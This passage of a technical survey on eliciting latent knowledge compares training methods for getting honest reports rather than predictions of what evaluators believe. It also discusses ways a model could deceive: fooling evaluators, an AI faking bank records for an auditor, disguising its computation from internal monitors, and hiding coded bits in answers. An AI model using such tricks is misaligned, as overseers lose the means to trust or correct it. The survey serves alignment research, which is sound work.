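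Theorem 5.2 covers the case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The goal of saying what is true and the goal of matching the evaluator have the same optimal policies in the training situations, but they lead to different answers elsewhere whenever the evaluator is wrong. If the training strategy is indifferent between the robustly capable models, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, even though all the training feedback was correct.

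### How far the impossibility result reaches

Theorem 5.2 in Friedl and colleagues' paper rules out only a guarantee that such training produces an honest model, although the title refers to impossibility. The theorem shows that the training *may* produce the simulator, but it gives no probability. A method that produced an honest model 999 times out of 1,000 would not contradict it.

The theorem also applies only when the training strategy is indifferent between the two models. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once they have shown that an honest model and an evaluation simulator both do perfectly in training, the conclusion follows almost immediately from this definition. The more useful finding is that both models do perfectly even when every label is right. The theorem does not apply if the developers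 have good reason to think that their method is more likely to produce honest models, whether because of its inductive bias or because they also train on something inside the model. Anyone who hopes that honest answers come naturally is in effect claiming that real training is not indifferent, and the theorem does not address that claim.

Trainers can't simply borrow the methods economists use to get people to reveal private information. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain that this works because the winner actually receives the object. A person who questions a deployed model usually gives it no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce a model that stays honest without one.

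Some of their assumptions make the trainers' task easier. They assume the evaluator has a correct model of the world, so all its mistakes come from seeing too little. A real engineer would also misunderstand some of what they see. They also consider only questions about the value of a variable, such as whether a piece of code works, and leave out questions about cause and effect.

Their most important simplification is the shared set of variables, so the final step needs no translation. In Christiano's comparison, this would remove most of the 10,000 bits. If the diagram had 1,000 variables, for instance, it would take about 10 bits to pick out either the variable for whether the code works or the one for the engineer's verdict. Neither reporter would then be simpler than the other, and correct labels would still fit both. A complete dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones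 would make honest answers easier to learn, but trainers would still need another reason to expect the model to use it.

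## Training signals taken from answers and labels

Correct labels fit the direct translator and the human simulator equally well. To get the direct translator, trainers need evidence on which the two differ, and they can look for some of it without examining the model's activations. They can test a reporter on harder questions, wait until the truth is known, check whether its answers are consistent, compare them with other answers, or separate facts from claims in the training data.

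### From easy questions to hard ones

A reporter trained only on questions that people can answer will be honest on the rest only if the training method's inductive bias favours honesty. In 2021, Christiano proposed testing whether it does with a language model that has read a lot of English and French but few translations. Trainers who speak only English can use a textbook to check its answers about French grammar and a dictionary to check its definitions of French words, but they cannot tell whether a French writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict French text, so it has at least some information about tone. The trainers fine-tune it on grammar and definitions, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

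Christiano guessed that this would fail, but thought it much more likely to work if trainers also rejected implausible answers about tone. Even someone who speaks no French can see that a definition of *en colère* does not answer a question about how the author feels. A commenter on *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* thought a negative result was more than 80% likely, and expected that rejecting implausible answers would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the model has already read text that resembles honest answers about French, but not text that resembles convincing nonsense about it. The model might therefore be honest about French but not about subjects that nobody has written about.

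Later experiments mostly used exam questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. For example, they trained on high-school science and tested on college science, or trained on arithmetic problems with two or three steps and tested on problems with six to eleven. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

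(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

The measure divides the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy data by the gain from training on hard data. If a model gets 60% right without training, 66% after easy data and 68% after hard data, the result is 6/8, or 75%. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. Easy data can be the better choice because it costs less to label and people make fewer mistakes labelling it. But the measure is a poor guide to how good the answers are, and it becomes unstable when training on hard data barely improves accuracy.

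Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got much less encouraging results. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, using a standard formula from educational testing. A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

They divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mainly on levels close to the one a model had trained on. As the gap grew, accuracy fell, sometimes below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

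Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, mostly had little to do with what was hard for models. Trainers can label what is easy for people, so Hase and colleagues' human measures are closer to the vault owner's situation. But questions that are easy for people may include some of the hardest for a model, which would make generalizing to "hard" questions look easier than it is. The training method may also matter, because Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods and found that all except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on hard problems after training on easy ones. The same models had more trouble when only the problem's representation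 changed. If that pattern holds more widely, a reporter might work on longer break-ins but fail when the predictor starts to represent them with different variables.

None of these exam results can distinguish the two reporters, because the people who wrote the hard questions knew the answers. A model that predicted the answer key would score as well as one that worked out the truth.

### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

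Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a supervisor whose answers are often wrong. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. A large model that merely imitates its supervisor repeats the supervisor's mistakes. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

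where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A perfect imitator scores 0, and a student that does as well as if its labels had all been correct scores 1.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on 22 language tasks. Stronger models trained on weaker models' labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants. A model trained on flawed labels can therefore outperform the model that produced them, but by how much depends heavily on the task.

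The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. This agrees with Christiano's argument that predictable labelling errors eventually favour the human simulator.

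To discourage the student from imitating its supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term reinforces whichever answer the student already assigns the higher probability. This helps if that answer is true, but if the student were predicting what a person would say, the term would make it more confident in that prediction.

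Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although Christiano's argument suggests they would copy more, because a more capable model should predict its supervisor better. But Burns and colleagues point out that their students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small language model, while future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. The students had also read text by people who could do these tasks, so the correct answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. Both differences make the experiment easier than supervising a model that knows things nobody has written down.

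Later work has found these gains are fragile. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor labelled images unlike those it had learned from. In 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images, the student did worse than its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones, and tries to close it by using the model's activations to decide which weak labels to trust.

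*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make models more honest, using a collection of models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of avoiding deception worked best. This is good evidence that some honesty carries over from one kind of question to another. However, a model that lies already has an answer it believes and could give instead. A human simulator attached to the vault predictor may never have learned to translate the predictor's internal state. If so, asking it to be honest would not enable it to do so.

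### Truths that come out later

A trainer can also use cases that fooled people at the time but became clear later. Suppose thieves secretly empty 1,000 vaults while the cameras keep showing diamonds, and the owners discover 200 of the thefts within a year. The trainer includes those 200 cases in the reporter's training data and leaves out the other 800. A human simulator that answers as the owners would have on the day of the theft gets all 200 wrong, so training on these cases strongly penalizes it.

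Whether this training signal favours the direct translator depends on how the owners discovered the thefts. If they chose 200 vaults at random and opened them, nothing in the plan or the footage indicates which thefts would be discovered. A reporter that has learned to answer "stolen" for these 200 has no general rule for answering differently about the other 800. But if the owners found only the clumsy thefts, where a fake screen ripped, a reporter can learn to say "stolen" for clumsy thefts and "safe" for skilful ones. That reporter is still a human simulator, but it predicts what the owners will believe after a year. Both it and the direct translator get every label right.

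Random inspections are therefore more useful than the same number of accidental discoveries, but they work only if they reveal the truth. A sensor left out of training can serve as an inspection, as long as the plan does not fool that sensor too. If a plan fools each of four sensors independently with probability 0.9, and one of the four was left out of training, that sensor exposes a tenth of the cases in which the other three are fooled. If the plan instead takes over the computer that records all four, the left-out sensor exposes none.

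Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets in which several measurements can be wrong at once. One dataset represents the vault with short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, which a "protector" and a "robber" then change. Three measurements check the greatest hardness in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, earlier lines rewrite the vault's reports of its shine and contents, and the robber then takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

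The trainers get a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes do not. In the vault data, the untrusted set has 20,000 programs. In 40% of them, the diamond is there and all measurements are positive, and in another 10%, all measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. The task is to tell these two groups apart without seeing a correct label from the untrusted set. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random program from the first group above a random one from the second, so guessing scores 0.5.

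One of the better methods uses examples of failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and one does not, the trainers know something odd has happened, even if they do not know whether the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate these cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where all measurements were positive. The hope is that successful tampering looks, inside the model, like tampering that nearly succeeded.

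This hope was partly justified. The method beat simple baselines on the vault programs and did best on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, in which the AI sometimes fakes its bank records to deceive an auditor, though it was still far from perfect there. On a dataset of computer functions and their test cases, no method came close to a probe trained on the truth, and the simple baselines beat the more elaborate methods. This may be partly because the dataset contains no failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind, but the models also had trouble predicting the test results at all.

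Probes trained only on easy cases can also do worse than chance on other cases. Those trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, so they tended to rate the faked profits as more genuine than the real ones.

Trusted cases can also contain mistakes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a detector that compares new inputs with a trusted set, using an image classifier with a hidden trigger planted by attackers. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the score of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. When they contained a different trigger, the score did not change. Although the test did not involve tampered sensors, it suggests that if the vault's owner mistook one kind of tampering for normal operation, the detector would become worse at finding that kind in particular.

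### Rewarding consistent answers

Consistency checks need no correct labels, since the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1 whatever the truth is. In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt used this rule to train a probe, in a method they called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They adjusted the activations so that the probe could not simply detect the words "yes" and "no". The probe outputs a probability p for each statement, and its loss for each pair is

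[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, so a probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25 instead of zero. The method learns without being given correct answers. Across five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71% of the time on average, slightly more than the 67% from asking the models directly.

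The loss does not depend on whether an answer is true. If h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss. For 500 questions there are 2⁵⁰⁰ such rules, including the one that reverses every correct answer. A linear probe can represent only some of them, but one of those may well be "a person would believe this". Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and showed that the problem occurs in practice. When they added irrelevant words or a fictional person's opinion to the prompts, the method often detected those features instead of truth.

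In the discussion of *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano hoped that trainers could add many checks, each ruling out more of the wrong ways to answer, until telling the truth was the easiest remaining way to pass them all. A commenter replied that a completely honest reporter would pass, but so would a coherent one that was often inaccurate, and so would every reporter in between. Christiano was not convinced that the inaccurate reporter was a serious possibility. He argued that a model has to do a lot of work to be coherent, and that it basically has to understand what people mean by their words.

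After a hidden theft, a human simulator can output that the diamond is on the pedestal, that the owner could sell it and that nobody has entered the room. These answers are consistent with each other because they all describe what the owner believes. Their falsehood shows only where they bear on something the owner can check. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, but the predictor's forecast is that a guard who opens the vault will find it empty, the two outputs contradict each other before anyone opens the vault. Checks of this kind are probably the best consistency checks because they connect the hidden fact to forecasts that training has tested, but they fail if the theft would be hidden from the guard too.

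The most successful recent method relies on a different kind of consistency. Wen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and few labels contradict each other. Roughly, they maximise

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. They then fine-tune the model on the labels it found. On checking answers to arithmetic problems, recognising common misconceptions and comparing chatbot replies, this worked about as well as training on the benchmarks' own labels.

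The results on misconceptions are encouraging, because a model that repeated popular beliefs would do badly. But people have written corrections of those misconceptions, so the model's training data contained both the mistake and the truth. The method finds whichever consistent pattern is most natural for the model, and only if the model already has that pattern, so it could not discover a preference that Wen and colleagues invented for poems that mention the sun. In a future predictor, "what the owner will believe" might be a more natural pattern than any human description of what happened to the diamond.

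### Scoring answers against other answers

Economists have studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. A person who gives answer k receives

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The last part is highest when a person's own predictions yⱼ match the actual shares, so it rewards accurate predictions.

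Suppose 30% of a group say that someone has tampered with the camera, but the group predicted, on average, that 20% would. "Tampered" then scores log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, and "not tampered" scores log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13, although most people chose it. This can favour honesty because people who have seen a sign of tampering have some reason to think others have seen it too, so they expect "tampered" to be a more common answer than the rest of the group does. Prelec proved that in a large group, if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and gets independent evidence, nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest.

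Self-resolving prediction markets apply a similar idea to forecasts. Agents report their probabilities one after another, and after each report the market closes with some probability. The market pays all but a few of them according to how well they predicted the final agent's report, which stands in for the outcome nobody can observe. If the final agent reports probability r for tampering, an earlier agent who reported p receives

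r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p).

An agent's best report p is the average value it expects the final agent's report r to have. Suppose an agent puts the probability that the camera has been tampered with at 0.9, and expects the next clue to raise this to 1 with probability 0.8 or lower it to 0.5 with probability 0.2. The expected value of r is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent does best by reporting its own belief. This method works because the final agent has seen all the earlier reports and so has more information. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if every agent expects the others to be honest.

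If the agent expects the final agent to report 0.02 because the owner believes it, then its own best report is also 0.02. The payment formula is the same whether the final agent is honest or repeats the owner's belief, so the market gives agents a reason to be honest only if they already expect the final agent to be honest.

Christiano has considered a simpler arrangement, in which trainers ask two models the same question, do not let them communicate, and reward them if they agree. The truth is an obvious thing for them to agree on, but it is not the only one and may not be the best. Suppose each model can work out whether a thief has tampered with the camera 90% of the time and can predict the owner's belief 98% of the time, with independent errors:

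| What both models answer | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| Their best guess at the truth | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| What the owner would believe | 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 96% |
| "The camera is fine", every time | 100% |

The models can converge on the same false answer without communicating. They may have learned from the same text and the same human labels, and both can predict what people would believe. Training that rewards agreement then reinforces this tendency.

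Prelec's score removes the reward for always giving the same answer. If everyone says "fine" and everyone predicts this, the answer is as common as expected and earns log(1/1) = 0. But identical copies of a model that all report the truth, and predict that the others will, also earn 0. Trainers would have to give the copies different evidence, such as readings from different sensors. Each copy could then report either what its sensor implies about the theft or what a person looking at that sensor would conclude. The score is computed only from the answers, so it cannot directly distinguish these two kinds of report. Christiano described the same problem for a single model, which could answer the second question in place of the first. Including some answerers known to be honest would help, but trainers who could identify them would already have solved much of the problem.

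### Separating facts from claims

A language model learns from text in which true statements, mistakes and lies all look alike. Training rewards it for predicting that a guard will write "the camera was working", whether or not it was. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain its data instead of imitating the people who produced them. It would form theories about the world, give them probabilities and use them to answer questions, without goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

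As one part of this approach, trainers mark some statements as established, such as proven theorems or careful measurements, and leave the rest attributed to whoever made them. The report establishes that the guard wrote "the camera was working", but whether the camera was working is a separate hidden variable, which may have caused the guard to write it. After training, trainers ask the model for the probability of a statement without attributing it to anyone. The human simulator's answer then belongs to a different question, about what a person would say, so the model has less reason to give it when asked about the world.

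A model can learn a good deal about reliability from claims alone. Suppose three witnesses answer many yes-or-no questions, make independent errors and are equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. If witness i is right with probability qᵢ, let aᵢ = 2qᵢ − 1. If two witnesses agree a fraction A of the time, then 2A − 1 is the product of their values of a. For agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, this gives

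a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24,

and so a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The first witness is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time in the first case, or 20% and 30% in the second. A few established facts are enough to decide between the two cases, after which the model can estimate the truth of claims that nobody has checked.

This calculation depends on the witnesses making independent errors, and tampering tends to make their errors dependent. If all three witnesses watch the same camera, their statements all depend on its picture. The model would then learn how reliably each witness describes the picture rather than what happened. The established facts would fit this interpretation as long as the camera was working when the trainers established them. To correct it, the trainers need established facts about cases where the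 camera was wrong, and facts about those cases are hard to establish.

The mark is also a label that people assign, so a model could learn either the honest rule, that it means "this is true", or the rule that it means "careful people would accept this as established". Friedl and colleagues say that their results on feedback apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Marked data may still make the honest rule easier to learn, because the model no longer has to treat people's statements and the facts as the same kind of thing. The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not report a trained Scientist AI, so it does not show how large this advantage would be. Researchers could measure it by training two models on the same text, one with the marks and one without, and asking both about events where everyone quoted in the text was deceived in the same way.

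## Training signals taken from the internal computation

Two reporters that give the same answer to every training question may still compute those answers differently. Trainers can use the difference by adding a penalty to the loss that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss on the answers, so the penalty decides between them. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough and that the loss would have to depend on the model's structure. Trainers then need a property that costs the human simulator more than the direct translator, whatever the predictor looks like inside.

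### Penalties on size and time

A direct translator needs only definitions, such as what counts as a diamond in the predictor's variables, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising complexity, for example with weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Training a separate reporter for each type of question would widen the difference in complexity. A direct translator that only reports where diamonds are needs very few definitions, but a human simulator for the same question still needs most of what people know about thieves and cameras.

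Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose the human model takes 5,000 bits to describe, and a reporter has to define ten concepts. At 100 bits per definition, the direct translator takes 1,000 bits, so it is simpler than the human model. If the predictor represents atoms and each definition takes 1,000 bits, the direct translator takes 10,000 bits and is more complex. With only two concepts to define, it would take 2,000 bits and be simpler again, but only until each definition took more than 2,500 bits. Definitions in terms of physics could not keep growing forever, but Christiano and colleagues think other kinds of ontology mismatch could have the same effect.

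Penalising computation time looks better at first, because the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Inference can be extremely slow, so this advantage could last even as predictors grow.

But the inferences people make about training cases may be easy. Suppose the simulator needs a million steps to work out what an owner would conclude from a clear picture of a diamond, however large the predictor is. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the direct translator has to process each one, the simulator is ten million times faster. For the direct translator to be faster, the training data would have to include questions that are hard for people to reason about but easy to look up. Trainers also have to label these questions, and a simulator may be able to copy whatever quick method they use.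 Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one about complexity, and could not rule out that a clever dataset would work.

In his 2020 essay, Christiano gave another reason to expect honest answers to be faster: an honest model can skip the step of deciding strategically what to say. One commenter pointed out that an honest model must still choose between true statements. The commenter thought this left little difference in speed, because honest and dishonest models both have to work out something like what the trainer wants to hear. The commenter guessed that the honest model would usually be faster, because it has fewer statements to choose from, but was not sure.

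The objection matters less for yes-or-no questions, because an honest reporter can give only one answer. However, Christiano's remark does little to rule out the human simulator in the vault. That reporter works out what the owner would believe directly from the predicted picture, without first determining what is true, so it has no separate strategic step to skip.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano. A reader argued that an honest answer to an open question depends on what the asker cares about, so a good honest reporter would need to predict people anyway. The reply was that trainers could first get honest answers to closed questions, then use them in a debate about which longer answer is best. The reader thought the same problem would arise in the debate, since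 trainers would need honest judgments of it rather than predictions of human judgments.

### Penalising what the reporter reads

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A direct translator does not need the video, because it can read the diamond's position from an earlier stage. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. This is like attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works. Trainers must also penalise the reporter's own computation, or it could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

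Suppose the predictor simulates events in order. A robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen rips at minute 70. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" once the simulation reaches minute 10. The human simulator has to wait until minute 70, because it isn't clear before then that the owner will find out, so the penalty favours the direct translator.

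Rewarding speed favours the human simulator when the robber is more careful and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Suppose he takes permanent control of the camera at minute 5 and decides at minute 10 whether to steal the diamond. The owner's belief is then settled five minutes before the diamond's fate. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be there or the owner will believe it is. Training would reward this shortcut if it saved time on even a few cases that people had labelled correctly, such as one where the robber tampers with the camera and then leaves empty-handed.

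Another proposal relied on the direct translator's dependence on the details of one predictor. If we rearranged the predictor's internal variables without changing the videos it produces, the translator would produce nonsense, while the human simulator would work as before. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters that give plausible answers with many different predictors. A human simulator could avoid this penalty by checking whether the predictor is the one it was trained with, and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. It would have to store a description of the predictor, but that description could be short even for an enormous predictor if a few physical laws governed all its variables.

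Trainers could also compare answers about nearly identical plans. If tampering is obvious in one plan and hidden in the other, the direct translator reports it in both and the human simulator in only one, which should look suspicious. The simulator would have to account for a huge number of possible comparisons to avoid such inconsistencies, and answering honestly might then take the least computation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some method of cheating always exists, and that the computation it requires might depend only on how people think, not on the predictor's size. But they did not consider their argument conclusive, and they thought these checks made penalties on computation more plausible. At the end of 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

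### A model with two heads

Christiano's two-headed scheme, also from 2021, uses the fact that the two reporters share nearly all their computation, which none of these penalties does. In his example, the shared world model takes N bits to specify, the direct translator's final step takes 10,000 more and the human simulator's takes 1,000. He noticed that much of the 10,000 is redundant, because the translator specifies what words mean and the world model already contains that information in its description of people who use language. He proposed specifying language once, in the honest head, and using it to describe the people in the world model in fewer bits.

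The model has one head that answers questions honestly and another that predicts what a person would say. Training fills in its parameters in two stages:

1. It chooses both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions.
2. It fills in the other half, keeping only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of reliable training questions.

The agreement requirement saves bits because it rules out most ways of completing the model. If only one in 16 versions makes the heads agree, each remaining version becomes 16 times as probable, which saves log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Christiano supposed that only one in 2^10,000 versions of the people in the world model would use language correctly, so the requirement saves 10,000 bits:

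| Part of the model | Bits |
|---|---|
| Half the world model | N/2 |
| Both heads | 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |
| The other half, given that the heads agree | N/2 − 10,000 |
| Total | N + 1,000 |

The human simulator needs exactly this many bits on its own. One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference in length between the two heads. Christiano answered that the 1,000 bits needed to look up what a person says do not affect how likely that person is to be right. His figure depends on the assumption that a randomly completed world model is no more likely to get language right than a randomly chosen honest head. If one in 2^6,000 of these world models used language correctly, the saving would be 6,000 bits and the total would be N + 5,000, so the human simulator would still be simpler.

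Even if the assumption holds, the scheme only removes the human simulator's advantage. Christiano did not expect it to favour honesty, so he added a second way of labelling data to do that.

The simple labelling process is to ask a person what happened. The complex one also uses camera footage, many other people's answers, computer records and AI assistance. Trainers collect a small dataset where the simple process is right, and a larger one that adds cases where the complex process caught a mistake. Christiano suggested making the larger dataset about 10% bigger than the small one. The heads have to agree on the small dataset, and the first head also has to fit the large one.

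Each head could learn the truth, the simple labels or the complex labels. Christiano assumed that predicting the complex labels takes 2,000 bits. The possible pairs then compare as follows:

| First head | Second head | Bits beyond N |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Simple labels | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Truth | Complex labels | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Complex labels | Truth | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
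| Truth | Truth | 10,000 |
| Complex labels | Complex labels | 2,000 |
| Complex labels | Simple labels | At least 2,000, minus what agreement saves |
| Simple labels | Any | Does not fit the large dataset |

Two identical heads have to be specified only once, but because they always agree, requiring agreement saves no bits. Training favors the honest first head as long as agreement between the complex and simple labels saves fewer than 1,000 bits. Christiano expected this saving to be small because the two processes usually give the same label.

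The margin is not large. If predicting the complex labels took only 1,300 bits and agreement saved 500, that pair would need N + 800 bits and be selected instead. The first head would then be right about all tampering that a thorough investigation can detect, and wrong about the rest. Christiano hoped that the complex process would be hard to predict because it would use AI systems about as large as the model. He admitted that the argument needed somewhat heroic assumptions. It also requires labels with no mistakes the model could predict, so he proposed training only on pairs of answers where people are confident that one is better.

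### Problems with the two-headed scheme

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* analyses a simplified version of the scheme, in which training always finds the model with the fewest bits. The scheme lets a model save bits by requiring its heads to agree, but the model could have heads that agree only when some other condition holds. For instance, the condition could be that the world model predicts one part of every observation from another. That condition might determine most of the world model, including its description of how people use language.

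If predicting the observations already determined 7,000 of the 10,000 bits about language, agreement with the honest head would save only the other 3,000. Including that head would add 7,000 bits to the total, so the model would be simpler without it. The post describes this as probably the most serious problem for Christiano's original version.

One repair could be to require agreement on every possible question, not just those in the dataset. But people cannot answer every question correctly, so the repair has to exempt questions they would not understand. If the people in the world model understand nothing, every question is exempt and the heads never have to agree. Such people are very simple to describe, so meeting the requirement is no longer rare and saves almost nothing. The post calls this problem "humans with rocks for brains" and describes it as basically fatal to the repair.

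The scheme could also distort the world model. People might one day choose to live for a million years, and describing what they would say after that would take many bits. A model could save those bits by assuming that nobody ever makes this choice, and it would still fit all the data. Christiano had suggested a change to the training updates that should reduce the incentive to simplify the world in this way. In the post's analysis, a version of that change only halves the benefit of simplifying.

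The post suggests further repairs, such as requiring agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone can define those facts without referring to what people understand. These problems may matter less for gradient descent, which does not always find the shortest model. But the scheme's problems and advantages come from the same idealised calculation, so this is also a reason to doubt the saving of 10,000 bits.

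### The 2022 prizes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The rules had offered up to $50,000 for a sufficiently promising or original idea. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as none of the known counterexamples defeated it. ARC published new counterexamples to the main groups of winning proposals.

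Some entrants proposed looking for the model of people that a human simulator must contain. Trainers could give the reporter's activations to another network and penalise the reporter if the activations helped that network predict human behaviour. ARC objected that a human simulator can disguise its computation. Researchers consider it plausible that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that others can use it but learn nothing from inspecting it, and much weaker scrambling would defeat these tests. In Christiano's example, a 500-bit disguise would raise the simulator's final step from 1,000 bits to 1,500, still far below the direct translator's 10,000. In general, training against an internal monitor may teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

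The largest group of winners wanted to reward reporters whose answers help another AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's activations. Honest answers should help because they contain information about what is really happening, which a human simulator ignores. But a reporter could also pass information in code through its choice of words. If trainers allow only "yes" and "no", it can still send one bit with each answer to a question whose true answer nobody knows, such as one about what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Consistency checks make this harder, but ARC expected that some questions could always be used this way, especially when tampering was possible.

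Another winner proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. The sixth attempt takes 1/32 of a second, so it can fit between two frames of a camera recording 30 frames per second. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the fifth and sixth attempts, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal requires a definition of a small change in the world, which is difficult to give. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its activations but completely changes the facts, so honest answers may also change suddenly.

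Several entrants suggested starting with a small predictor, for which direct translation is probably the simplest way to answer, and enlarging it in steps. Trainers would penalise large changes to the reporter at each step. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of forecasting, unrelated to the first. The reporter then needs a new translation for the second way, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning one. The reporter would stay honest about whatever the predictor still worked out in the old way. Researchers could look for this failure, unlike a perfectly disguised simulator, by training predictors of increasing size.

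### Comparing the reasons behind a forecast

The vault's owner might be able to reject a dangerous plan without an honest reporter, just by knowing that the predictor expects to see a diamond for an unusual reason. Christiano and colleagues had already written that they mainly want to distinguish the normal explanation for a good picture from all the others, even if the model cannot describe what happened instead. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do this by comparing how a model produces an output with how it produces outputs on trusted examples.

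The comparison has to use the predictor's computation. A human simulator always predicts what the owner would believe, so its computation may look normal when the owner is deceived. The predictor's computation should change in that case, because the picture depends on the tampering instead of the diamond.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests whether two outputs depend on the model's parameters in the same way:

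1. Make many small random changes to the trained parameters, staying close to their original values.
2. For each changed model, measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. The new input has no label, so treat the original model's output as correct.
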